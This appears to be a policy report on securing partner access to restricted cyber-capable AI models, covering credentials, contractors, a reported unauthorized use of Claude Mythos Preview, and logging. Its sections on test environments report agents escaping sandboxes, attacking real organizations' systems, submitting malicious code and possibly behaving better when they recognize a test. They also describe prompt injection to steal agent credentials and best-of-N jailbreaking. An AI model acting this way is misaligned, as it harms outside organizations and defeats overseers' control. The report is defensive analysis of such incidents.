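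| Requests only from listed network addresses | OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber through the API | Enforced by default |
| A project or workspace other than the default one | OpenAI's API and Anthropic's Console, all tiers | Enforced |
| API keys that expire within seven days | Anthropic, Defense Access until December 15 | Enforced in the Console; the partner also attests |
| Phishing-resistant login | Anthropic, the two higher tiers now | Attested |
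| Company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices and outbound network controls | Anthropic, the two higher tiers | Attested |
| Single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | Anthropic, Specialized Access | Attested |

Anthropic's guide has conflicting rules for API keys in the two higher tiers. In the application instructions, Anthropic asks organizations to attest that they replace keys every seven days, but in the Console instructions it tells them to turn keys off. Partners who use the Console probably have to turn keys off, because a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. The attestation may be meant for partners who get access through a cloud host.

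Developers mostly enforce what they can observe on their own servers, including keys, workspaces and network addresses. They rely on the partner's attestations about its laptops and staff. Developers could also check for phishing-resistant login. Many identity providers can include the login method in the signed message they send when a user signs in, and a developer could refuse messages that don't list a passkey. The developer would still rely on the partner's own system, but it would get a new statement at each login instead of a single promise on an application form.

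Separate workspaces mainly help prevent accidents, such as a customer chatbot running with relaxed safeguards. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, OpenAI's models also keep their standard safeguards unless the request specifies Daybreak. Neither measure stops an administrator who deliberately connects the chatbot to the approved project.

Developers now allow some pass-through, in which an approved firm uses the model to serve its own customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a program that lets approved firms build the models into security products and client work. Anthropic reviews each product separately. It is accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. The login looks the same for an approved product and an unapproved one,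 so this control depends on people reviewing the product.

### An approved employee who shares on purpose

A tester at the bank could log in each morning with a hardware key and then let two friends outside the bank use the session. Binding tokens to the device wouldn't prevent this, because the requests would come from the bank's approved laptop. Rotating tokens wouldn't help either, because the tester's software would collect each new one automatically. Shorter sessions would only make the tester touch the key more often.

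What might help depends on how the friends use the session:

- The tester could send them a copy of the session token. A list of allowed network addresses would block it, because the friends' computers aren't on the bank's network. A token bound to the laptop's private key would fail on their machines too.
- The tester could let them control the laptop remotely, or run a small program on it that forwards their requests to the model. The requests then come from the right device and the right address. The bank's best defense is to manage the laptop so that staff can't install such software, and to block connections from the laptop to unknown servers.
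- The friends could send their questions by text message for the tester to type in. No login or network control will stop this.

Anthropic requires some of the same network and device measures in its higher tiers, but partners only attest to them. A bank that signs the form but lets testers install any software they like has no real protection against the forwarding program. OpenAI enforces its address list, but by default only for GPT-6 Cyber through the API. Everyone on the bank's network may also share the same few addresses.

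Separate logins for each person don't block any of these methods, but they link every request to a named tester. This is probably a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because the tester or their employer has already shown ID, and the tester would have to explain to the employer why the account was researching a hospital's systems. With a shared team login, the tester could claim that a colleague made the requests.

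Usage patterns may also reveal that a tester is sharing credentials, for example if the account is busy during the tester's holiday or switches between unrelated projects every few minutes. These signs are less reliable than they were when people typed every request, because a tester running several AI agents can legitimately generate heavy traffic overnight.

Together, these controls make deliberate sharing slower and riskier for the tester. A tester could still type in questions for two friends, but selling access on a large scale would need the forwarding program, which the bank has a fair chance of blocking if it really manages its devices.

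### Agents with credentials of their own

An AI agent working overnight can't touch a hardware key to authenticate, so it can either run inside a session that a person has opened or have its own credential.

When a model runs in a person's signed-in session, the provider can identify who is responsible. In August 2026, OpenAI required users of GPT-5.5-Cyber in Codex, its coding agent, to sign in as an approved user, and didn't accept an API key there. For the newer GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts either a user's login or a key from an approved project. With a key, access depends on the project, so the key alone doesn't identify the person making the request.

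Workload identity federation is a better option for agents than a shared key. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* introduces service accounts, which give software separate identities, and a partner can audit which program acted as which account. If the bank gives each agent its own service account, it can shut down one agent without stopping the rest. The bank also needs to record which employee started each run, because the service account identifies only the software.

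Service accounts may also weaken the limits on approved users. Anthropic's guide doesn't specify whether a service account counts towards the cap of 75 for Red Team Access. Suppose the bank builds an internal security assistant that reaches the model through one service account, and 500 employees use it. Anthropic's rules would still require all 500 to belong to the team in the application, but the seat counter might show only one extra user or none.

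Moving to federation doesn't always remove the stored secret either. In *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, a tutorial from the identity software company WSO2, the agent logs in to WSO2's identity server with an ID and a secret, receives a signed statement, and exchanges it for a short-lived Claude token. There is no Anthropic key to steal, but anyone who copies the agent's secret can get a token the same way.

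Agents are also unusually exposed to credential theft because they read material written by strangers. A malicious file in a code repository could contain instructions to print the agent's credentials or send them to an outside server. An agent that can run commands can often read any secret available to its process. A safer design keeps the token in a separate program that adds it to outgoing requests, so the agent can use the model without having the token. A hijacked agent could still send malicious requests while it runs, but it could not leak the token.

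## Contractors and vendors who can reach the model

The admission checks and login rules described so far cover organizations that ask to join a program. Other people can reach a restricted model without applying, because they work for a company that already has access.

Some of the outsiders who can reach the model work for the developer's vendors, the firms that supply training data or test models. Anthropic, for example, says that external partners create and help run some of its cybersecurity evaluations. Others are contractors for a partner in the program, such as a freelance tester whom a bank brings in for three months. Service firms also use the model on behalf of clients. The developer may have vetted the firm, but it hasn't vetted the hospital or retailer that the firm works for.

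A program that vets only partners gives the developer some control over the partners' contractors, because a partner has signed a contract and can lose its access. The program doesn't cover the developer's own vendors, who don't go through the application process. For example, the seat limits and attestations in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program apply to customers. Anthropic may impose equally strict terms on its vendors in private contracts, but outsiders reportedly gained access to its most restricted model through a vendor in April 2026.

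### The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and limited access to Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen. It also received screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

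One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's access to enter what Anthropic calls a vendor environment. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* describes this as a computer system reserved for Anthropic's outside vendors. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group's members, who met in a Discord channel about unreleased AI models, guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI models.

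Attackers breached Mercor separately, through the open-source tool LiteLLM, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor afterwards. The stolen data helped the group work out where to look, but the contractor's access let them in. Without an account, the data would presumably not have been enough, so Tom's Hardware goes too far when it concludes that Anthropic was breached because Mercor was. The Mercor link does suggest that a supplier can weaken a developer's security without having access to the restricted model.

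The group told Bloomberg that it used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity. It gave the model simple jobs such as building websites, reportedly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. When Quiroz-Gutierrez summarized the reporting on April 23, the group reportedly still had access.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor environment. It uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor environment or touched its own systems. This is limited reassurance, because the group behind the reported access wanted to use Mythos and could do so from the vendor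 environment without breaking into anything else.

#### What is still unknown

Neither Anthropic nor the vendor appears to have published a fuller account since. The vendor's name isn't public, and it isn't clear how many people used the model, when their access ended, or whether the contractor knowingly let the others in. Anthropic's statement refers to a report and not to anything the company had detected, which is weak evidence that it first heard of the problem from Bloomberg.

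Reports also differ on which credentials the group used. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that the group exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to several authorized contractors. SiliconANGLE mentions only the one member's credentials. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites unnamed people who linked the activity to an external development platform rather than the API that ordinary customers use. That claim fits Anthropic's statement, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

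Other claims are wrong. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* dates the launch to April 10, and its subtitle says the group got in through "Mercor's Backdoor", although none of the main reports identify Mercor as the vendor whose environment the group used. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News* calls the vendor environment "Project Glasswing", which is the name of Anthropic's whole program.

#### Which controls would have stopped it

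| Control | Would it have stopped the group? |
|---|---|
| Vetting partners | No. The contractor worked for one of Anthropic's vendors |
| A background check on the contractor | Probably not. A hobby interest in unreleased models wouldn't show up |
| A contract that forbids sharing | No, but it would give Anthropic and the vendor grounds to act afterwards |
| Keeping the model's address secret | No. The group guessed it |
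| Closing the accounts of people who leave | Probably not. The Next Web describes the contractor as currently employed |
| A credential bound to one device | Only if the others were using a copy of the contractor's login |
| Filters for dangerous prompts | No. The group was building websites |
| Separate permission for each model | Very likely, if the contractor's job didn't involve Mythos |
| Checking which accounts had used Mythos | It wouldn't have prevented the first use, but it could have ended the access within days |

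Separate permission for each model is the most interesting of these controls. A service can check that a login is genuine without checking which models it is allowed to use. If the contractor's account had no permission to use Mythos, the correct address should have been useless to the group. The group had to guess the address, which suggests that nobody had given it to the contractor, and so perhaps that the contractor wasn't supposed to be using the model. If the contractor was testing Mythos, this control wouldn't have helped, because the account would have needed permission.

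Anthropic now applies a check of this kind to its customers. Its *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* says that a request for a restricted model from the wrong workspace can return a 404 ("not found") error. A customer in an ordinary workspace who guesses a restricted model's name should therefore be unable to use the model. There is no public information on whether Anthropic's vendor environments have the same check.

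David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, instead blamed the program's size. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. That is a fair worry about large programs, but it doesn't explain this leak, because the contractor would still have had an account if Anthropic had cut Glasswing to five companies. Lindner also took the incident to mean that China must already have the model. The reporting contains no evidence of that, although an intelligence service could also recruit a contractor.

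Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the group had needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". He complained that access controls are often policies with no technical enforcement.

### What contracts can require of contractors

Contracts still matter because a developer can't build technical controls inside every company that a partner hires. But a bank's promise to a developer not to share access doesn't bind a freelance tester the bank hires.

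A flow-down clause obliges a partner to impose on its contractors the same duties it has accepted. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, which covers firms that promote and support the use of Anthropic's products, contains a clear example. The agreement doesn't give these firms access to any model, but its wording would suit a program that does. A member firm may pass Anthropic's confidential information only to representatives who need it and who have accepted confidentiality duties at least as protective as the firm's own. The firm is responsible for what those representatives do. It must also tell Anthropic within 72 hours about a confirmed security incident affecting that information.

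OpenAI has no equivalent clause in its terms for Trusted Access for Cyber. The addendum treats a customer's own "personnel" differently from third parties but doesn't define the word. A one-line definition would settle whether a freelancer who has worked in a bank's office for two years is personnel, as the bank could reasonably argue, or a third party, as OpenAI could.

OpenAI's reporting rule is better because a reasonable suspicion triggers it, whereas the 72-hour reporting period in Anthropic's partner agreement starts only when someone becomes aware of a confirmed incident. A vendor in a situation like the one in April might need weeks to confirm what had happened.

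For its two higher tiers, Anthropic relies on the team named in the application. The partner must give any contractor on that team a company account and a laptop the partner controls, and make sure the contractor has had a background check. The laptop is probably the most useful of these, because contractors often work for several clients from their own machine, and a partner can do little to secure a computer it doesn't own.

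Neither OpenAI's addendum nor Anthropic's program guide expressly requires a partner to report that an approved person has left. OpenAI's customers do have to report material changes, but one tester's departure probably wouldn't count as one. This may not matter much for employees, because the personnel department usually closes their accounts. But a contractor's assignment can end with a phone call between two managers, and the staffing agency may know about it days before anyone at the bank who can disable the login. The bank's contract with the agency should therefore require notice on the day an assignment ends.

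Developers might also want audit rights over subcontractors, which would let them inspect the records or systems of the firms a partner hires. OpenAI can demand more documents or assurances from a customer and suspend the customer's access if it isn't satisfied. But OpenAI has no express right to examine a contractor's laptop or logs, where the evidence would be after an incident like the one in April. The customer can hand over that evidence only if its contract with the contractor lets the customer collect it.

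Contractual promises become weaker with each added layer of subcontracting. A developer may work closely with a bank that tests its model, but the bank may know its staffing agency only slightly, and the agency may have met the tester once on a video call. Governments that share classified information with contractors require security clearances for the people involved as well as contractual promises.

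### Anthropic's rule for testing firms and OpenAI's for government contractors

Anthropic avoids part of the problem by dealing with testing firms directly. An organization that relies on an outside testing firm is supposed to have that firm apply for access itself. Anthropic can then see the firm's accreditations and later revoke the firm's access without revoking the organization's.

This rule is hard on very small contractors because Red Team Access isn't open to individuals. Someone who tests banks' systems alone, as many good testers do, may have to join a larger firm's team to use the model for that work.

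Under OpenAI's terms for government work, contractors, defense companies, integrators (firms that assemble systems from other companies' products) and security vendors may use the access, but only to support government work that OpenAI has approved. They can't use it to develop commercial products or pass it on to others further down the chain.

The government terms therefore focus on what the contractor does with the model, while Anthropic's rule focuses on who the contractor is. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because OpenAI also restricts government access to approved users and so should know something about the contractor's staff. On OpenAI's newer application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, applicants state whether they are a government entity or directly support one, which suggests that contractors can apply for themselves.

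OpenAI has a practical reason to give contractors access. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* describes OpenAI's plan, published in April, to offer the program to federal, state and local defenders, including those who protect public health systems and emergency services. A county with a two-person IT department is unlikely to have its own malware analyst. Many of these agencies would get little from the model if only government employees could use it.

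It is difficult to check whether a contractor uses the model only for approved purposes. Suppose a security vendor has government access to help protect a state's benefits system, and also sells a commercial product built on similar code. Its engineers could ask the model about the product, and the requests might look just like the approved ones. Anthropic's rule doesn't solve this either once the firm has access.

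Anthropic is warier of some government contractors than OpenAI seems to be. In an October version of its guide, Anthropic explained that it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on the capabilities or put them to other uses. Anthropic might therefore be slower to approve a contractor that OpenAI's government terms would suit well.

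### Firms that use the model for clients

A firm in the Cyber Verification Program needs a further approval for each service or product it offers to clients, and Anthropic sorts these into three classes. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Class | What the client can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work, such as a report or patched code, after the firm's staff have reviewed it | Open |
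| Constrained product | Use a tool built on the model, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data retention switched on |
| Unconstrained product | Anything else, such as writing prompts or reading the model's answers as written | Not yet available |

A client counts as having access to the model if they can prompt it or see its raw output. A client who can write prompts is in effect an unvetted user. Raw output is a risk even when the client can't choose the questions, because the model might write a working exploit while answering a harmless one. If the client receives only a report, the tester has a chance to remove the exploit first.

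ThaiCERT describes an Anthropic plan that suggests what a constrained product might look like. People would reach Mythos 5 through partners' security tools, such as the threat-detection systems that hospitals and utilities already use. A hospital's analyst would see an alert with an explanation but would have no text box for prompting the model, and so could not ask it for malware.

Constrained products are still riskier than managed services. For example, if a product scans uploaded code for flaws, a client could upload code stolen from a competitor and get back a list of ways to attack it, without writing a prompt. In a managed service, the firm's staff can ask who owns the code. This may be why Anthropic opened managed services first and has so far opened constrained products only at the lowest tier and with data retention.

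To register a service, the firm describes how it runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. The October guide also mentioned six security commitments for managed services, without listing them. The firm also accepts a separate contract, the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. The guide doesn't set out the addendum's terms, so it's unclear whether they include a flow-down clause for the firm's subcontractors. Anthropic can remove a firm from the whole program for serving clients without approval.

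### A bank hires a testing firm

Suppose a bank wants an outside firm to attack its payment software before a new release. The bank's own red team already has Red Team Access, and the quickest solution would be to add the firm's four testers to the bank's workspace. Anthropic's rules don't allow that, because the four aren't on the team that the bank named in its application. The proper route is longer:

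1. The firm applies for Red Team Access in its own name, using its testing accreditation as evidence. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but has been taking longer.
2. Once it has access, the firm registers its testing work as a managed service and accepts the addendum. This review takes about a week.
3. Someone at the bank with authority over the payment software approves the test in writing, including which systems the firm may attack and when.
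4. The firm's testers run the model from the firm's own accounts and laptops.
5. The testers check what the model found and send the bank a report.

The bank should therefore allow at least three weeks the first time. Anthropic approves the service rather than each client, so the firm could test a second bank the following month without another application. The guide doesn't ask for a list of clients, so Anthropic may never learn which banks the firm works for. Anthropic relies on the firm to check that each client owns the systems it wants tested.

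Suppose one of the four testers falls ill and the firm calls in a freelancer. Under Anthropic's rules, the firm can give the freelancer access only as a member of its named team, with a company account, a managed laptop and a background check. If that takes a week, the firm will be tempted to keep to the schedule by lending the freelancer the sick tester's login, and the bank would probably never find out. The bank can reduce the temptation in its own contract with the firm. The contract can require the firm to name everyone who works on the test and get the bank's consent before bringing in anyone new, and it can extend the deadline when a replacement needs vetting.

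The bank may also want the exploit itself, because its engineers will fix a flaw faster if they can run the exploit, but they aren't allowed to see the model's raw output. The testers could presumably check the exploit, remove anything the bank doesn't need and attach it to the report as part of the finished work. Anthropic's guide doesn't address this, so the firm would be wise to ask about it when describing what its clients receive.

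## Test environments run by partners and outside evaluators

The group that used Mythos in April went through a vendor's system to reach the model. If a partner's system is open to the internet, a model working as an agent can also go through it to attack computers whose owners have no connection to the program. Vetting and hardware keys don't prevent such attacks, because everyone involved is authorized.

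Outside evaluators run the riskiest tests, because developers often turn off the filters that would hide what a model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that turning them off is safe only if the test environment keeps the model contained. An evaluator's network settings are therefore part of the program's security, even though the developer doesn't control them.

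### Tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic counted these as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same organization. All six runs used environments from Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv.

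The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were online, and neither company knew. Irregular later wrote in a blog post that it had "unintentionally" made internet access available, CyberScoop reported.

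In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of that company's live data. In another, harmful code from the test ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

The same error affected Irregular's other clients. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models, running in Irregular's environment, had exploited a real website. ComplexDiscovery traces a similar incident, disclosed by Meta, to Irregular.

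In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in an environment from the same partner. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached real systems in January, but Anthropic found out only in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on those statements. Mythos 5 had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An accurate prompt would probably have helped, but would be a weak barrier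 on its own.

Britain's AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. According to its *Incident Report*, published on August 4, AISI ran an exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

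This rate can't be compared with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, although it looks far worse. Anthropic's total mixes many kinds of tests, and BTW Media rightly warns against treating it as a failure rate. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so it appeared to the agent to have no permitted solution.

In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, and the project's maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it and that alert people, not a technical barrier, prevented it.

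### Controls that would have helped

#### Blocking outbound traffic

The most useful control is to block all outbound connections except those on a short list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks evaluators to allow only the connection to the model's API by default and to keep API keys outside the test environment. This would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, regardless of what Claude believed about its surroundings.

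Blocking all internet access wouldn't have suited AISI's test, which needed some. AISI is now building finer controls, which could let an agent reach only some sites. Even a short list of allowed sites can leave a way out if it includes one where anyone can post. AISI's most serious case happened on GitHub, which an agent might well need for tools. Where possible, it is safer for the evaluator to copy the tools into the environment beforehand.

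#### Agreeing on what "isolated" means

An "isolated" test environment can mean one where the model can't get into the evaluator's other systems, or one where it can't reach the internet. AISI's agents never broke into its other systems, but they had internet access throughout. If a contract requires only an "isolated environment", the developer and the evaluator could interpret the requirement differently.

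A better agreement would list the permitted connections and specify how the evaluator will test that all others are closed. A basic test is to try several outside addresses from inside the environment before each run and cancel the run if any responds. Anthropic now asks for a configuration check before every evaluation. It also wants evaluators to have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and without internet access.

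Evaluators should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a route outside the exercise.

#### Authorizing targets in advance

None of the prompts in the Irregular incidents specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt did name the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but it didn't explain what they could do with the open internet.

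Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. It also wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if a configuration error makes the factual claim false.

A model can still ignore an instruction. BTW Media argues that the common defect was that no independent system decided whether a destination was authorized. A gateway could make that decision by keeping a list of systems whose owners have agreed to the test and blocking traffic to all others. Evaluators should also check whether the names of invented companies match real web addresses, which would take minutes.

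#### Watching the run and being able to stop it

Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person with a working alarm and the authority to stop a run would have had plenty of time to intervene.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier, on July 25. AISI's monitoring was designed for general security and didn't follow the test as it ran.

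Anthropic found in tests that monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught these behaviors. Evaluators should probably also monitor network traffic, since a connection to an outside address appears in the log regardless of the model's reasoning.

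#### Naming an owner and giving notice

Anthropic lists checks that both it and Irregular could have made but didn't. When two organizations share a duty, each can easily assume that the other has done it. BTW Media asks whether a named person must approve outbound access. A contract could go a little further and require one person at the evaluator to approve the network settings and one at the developer to confirm the test results. Anthropic's published practices require a human to receive alerts, but they don't make a named person responsible for the boundary.

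The organizations also took days to notify each other:

| Incident | Discovered | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Irregular's environment | July 24 | Anthropic contacted Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's environment | Date not published | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 |
| AISI's test | July 28 | AISI told OpenAI on August 3 |

AISI may have needed some of those six days to find OpenAI's small part in the incident. But even three days is a long time for a company whose passwords have been taken. Affected outsiders should be notified as soon as there is a reasonable suspicion, just as OpenAI's customers must already report suspected unauthorized use.

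### What the organizations changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and asked every organization that tests them with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the new practices. It had resumed the tests by August 31. AISI is adding live monitoring and will require a justification each time it grants internet access. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, credentials, stop conditions and incident notices. Irregular is strengthening its environments and writing a white paper on containment.

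Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious problems that the company found later, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved US government sites. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) adds that the cut will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

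The August practices cover evaluations but not other work by ordinary partners. A bank's approved red team, for example, may also run agents with few safeguards on a network the bank configured itself. Anthropic said in August that it was developing companion practices for partners with access to Mythos 5. Until those apply, a bank could repeat Irregular's mistake without breaking the evaluation rules.

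Newer models may behave better, but partners shouldn't rely on this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. The two organizations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognized the test. If they recognized the test, their good behavior is weak evidence of what they would do on a real network.

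Nearly all of this evidence comes from the organizations whose tests went wrong. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks and could be extended. METR had apparently not published its findings by late October. AISI also planned a METR review but was still settling its scope in August. METR worked faster on the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. It published that investigation on August 26, after six days on site at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

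### How much access evaluators need

Stricter controls could add to a familiar complaint that outside evaluators get too little access or time. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under these limits will miss dangerous capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

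Short deadlines probably weaken security as well as the findings. Anthropic wants evaluators to test their sandboxes at length before they begin, and an evaluator with one week for the whole job will be tempted to skip that testing.

Greater access is harder to secure. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The security measures in the table combine their suggestions with Anthropic's isolation practices.

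| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit | Security it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model | Temporary accounts; strict network isolation if the filters are off and the model can run commands |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A large jump in capability | The above, plus secure storage for custom training data and any weaknesses found in the filters |
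| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | The above, plus weights that stay on the developer's servers or evaluators who work on site; records of what each person opened |

The levels are a good guide to protecting the developer's secrets. With grey-box access, for example, an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to words, and with white-box access they might recover some of the weights.

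Access levels are a poor guide to the danger a test poses to outsiders. Turning off a model's filters counts as black-box access, and none of the summer's incidents seems to have required more than that. An AL1 test of a hacking agent may need much stricter network controls than an AL3 study of a model that can't run commands. Developers should therefore base network controls on what the model can do during the test, and information protections on the access level.

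Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole an API key from a researcher's publicly accessible server and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because heavy usage is normal for an evaluator. The key worked only for public models. METR separately protects credentials for unreleased models and models without safeguards, and this researcher had no access to those credentials. In May, METR faced a longer attack from people who may have been looking for access to frontier models. It believes they got no sensitive data.

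A developer can avoid some of these problems by hosting evaluators in its own offices. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These employees see more than most outside evaluators do, and Anthropic can secure the machines they use.

Embedding may reduce evaluators' independence, since Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. These terms are still better than those for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), whose reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and gave the company a veto over publication, which it didn't use. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded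 evaluators should see. Embedding also doesn't suit every test. AISI's exercise compared seven models from more than one developer, which would be hard to do from inside a single developer.

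## Logging, data retention and the detection of misuse

The number of requests did not reveal the thieves who used METR's stolen API key. A log, the record a service keeps of each request, can contain much more than request counts. After a suspicious request, an investigator needs the log to establish who made it, under which approval, and what the model returned.

### What a log has to record

| The investigator asks | The log needs | Who usually has it |
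|---|---|---|
| Which person made the request? | A separate ID for each user, plus the credential and device; for an AI agent, the employee who started the run | The partner |
| Under which approval? | The workspace and its tier at that moment, the model, and the system owner's permission for the test | The developer has the tier; the partner has the permission |
| What came back? | The prompt, the answer and any commands the agent ran | Whoever stores the content |

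The evidence is therefore usually split. The developer can see that a request for an exploit came from a workspace with Red Team Access, but only the bank knows whether anyone had agreed to the test.

Logs that record only the organization behind each request cannot identify the user who sent it. A suspicious request from a bank with 75 approved users could have come from any of them, or from someone using stolen credentials. Separate logins make it possible to trace requests to individual accounts when people sign in. API requests are harder to attribute because a whole team's scripts may share one key.

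OpenAI's safety identifier is a string that the customer's software attaches to each request to identify the user. The customer normally makes it by hashing the username, which turns the name into a fixed code. OpenAI can then link suspicious requests to one user without learning who it was, and the customer can look up the name. OpenAI recommends these identifiers in its general API guidance but doesn't require them. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises customers to store an ID with every call and also lets them choose whether to pass user IDs to Anthropic.

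Optional user identifiers seem too weak for a program that relaxes safeguards. Partners have an incentive to send them, because without them OpenAI may suspend the whole organization over one user's suspicious activity. But the partner's software supplies the identifier, so a carelessly written script can attach the same one to every user's requests.

When a team shares a login, the log records everyone's activity under one user, so the bank has to work out from laptop records and holiday calendars who was at the keyboard. Misuse is also harder to notice among the other testers' work.

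### Why Anthropic wanted 30 days of data

Under zero data retention, the developer can't look up the model's responses. It can still screen each request as it passes, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. The developer may therefore know that a classifier flagged a request, and when, without having the text.

Screening requests one at a time misses attacks that consist of many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 300 would succeed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that checks each request separately would record nearly all of these attempts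 as successful blocks.

Other attacks consist of requests that look harmless individually. An OpenAI representative gave reporters the example of a series of questions that each resembled ordinary research but together suggested a cyberattack (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*). *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

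Stolen credentials are the most relevant case for trusted-tester programs. A thief with a participating bank's key sends requests that the bank is allowed to send, so the developer has to detect the theft from a change in the bank's usual behavior. The developer can't do that if it deletes all logs immediately.

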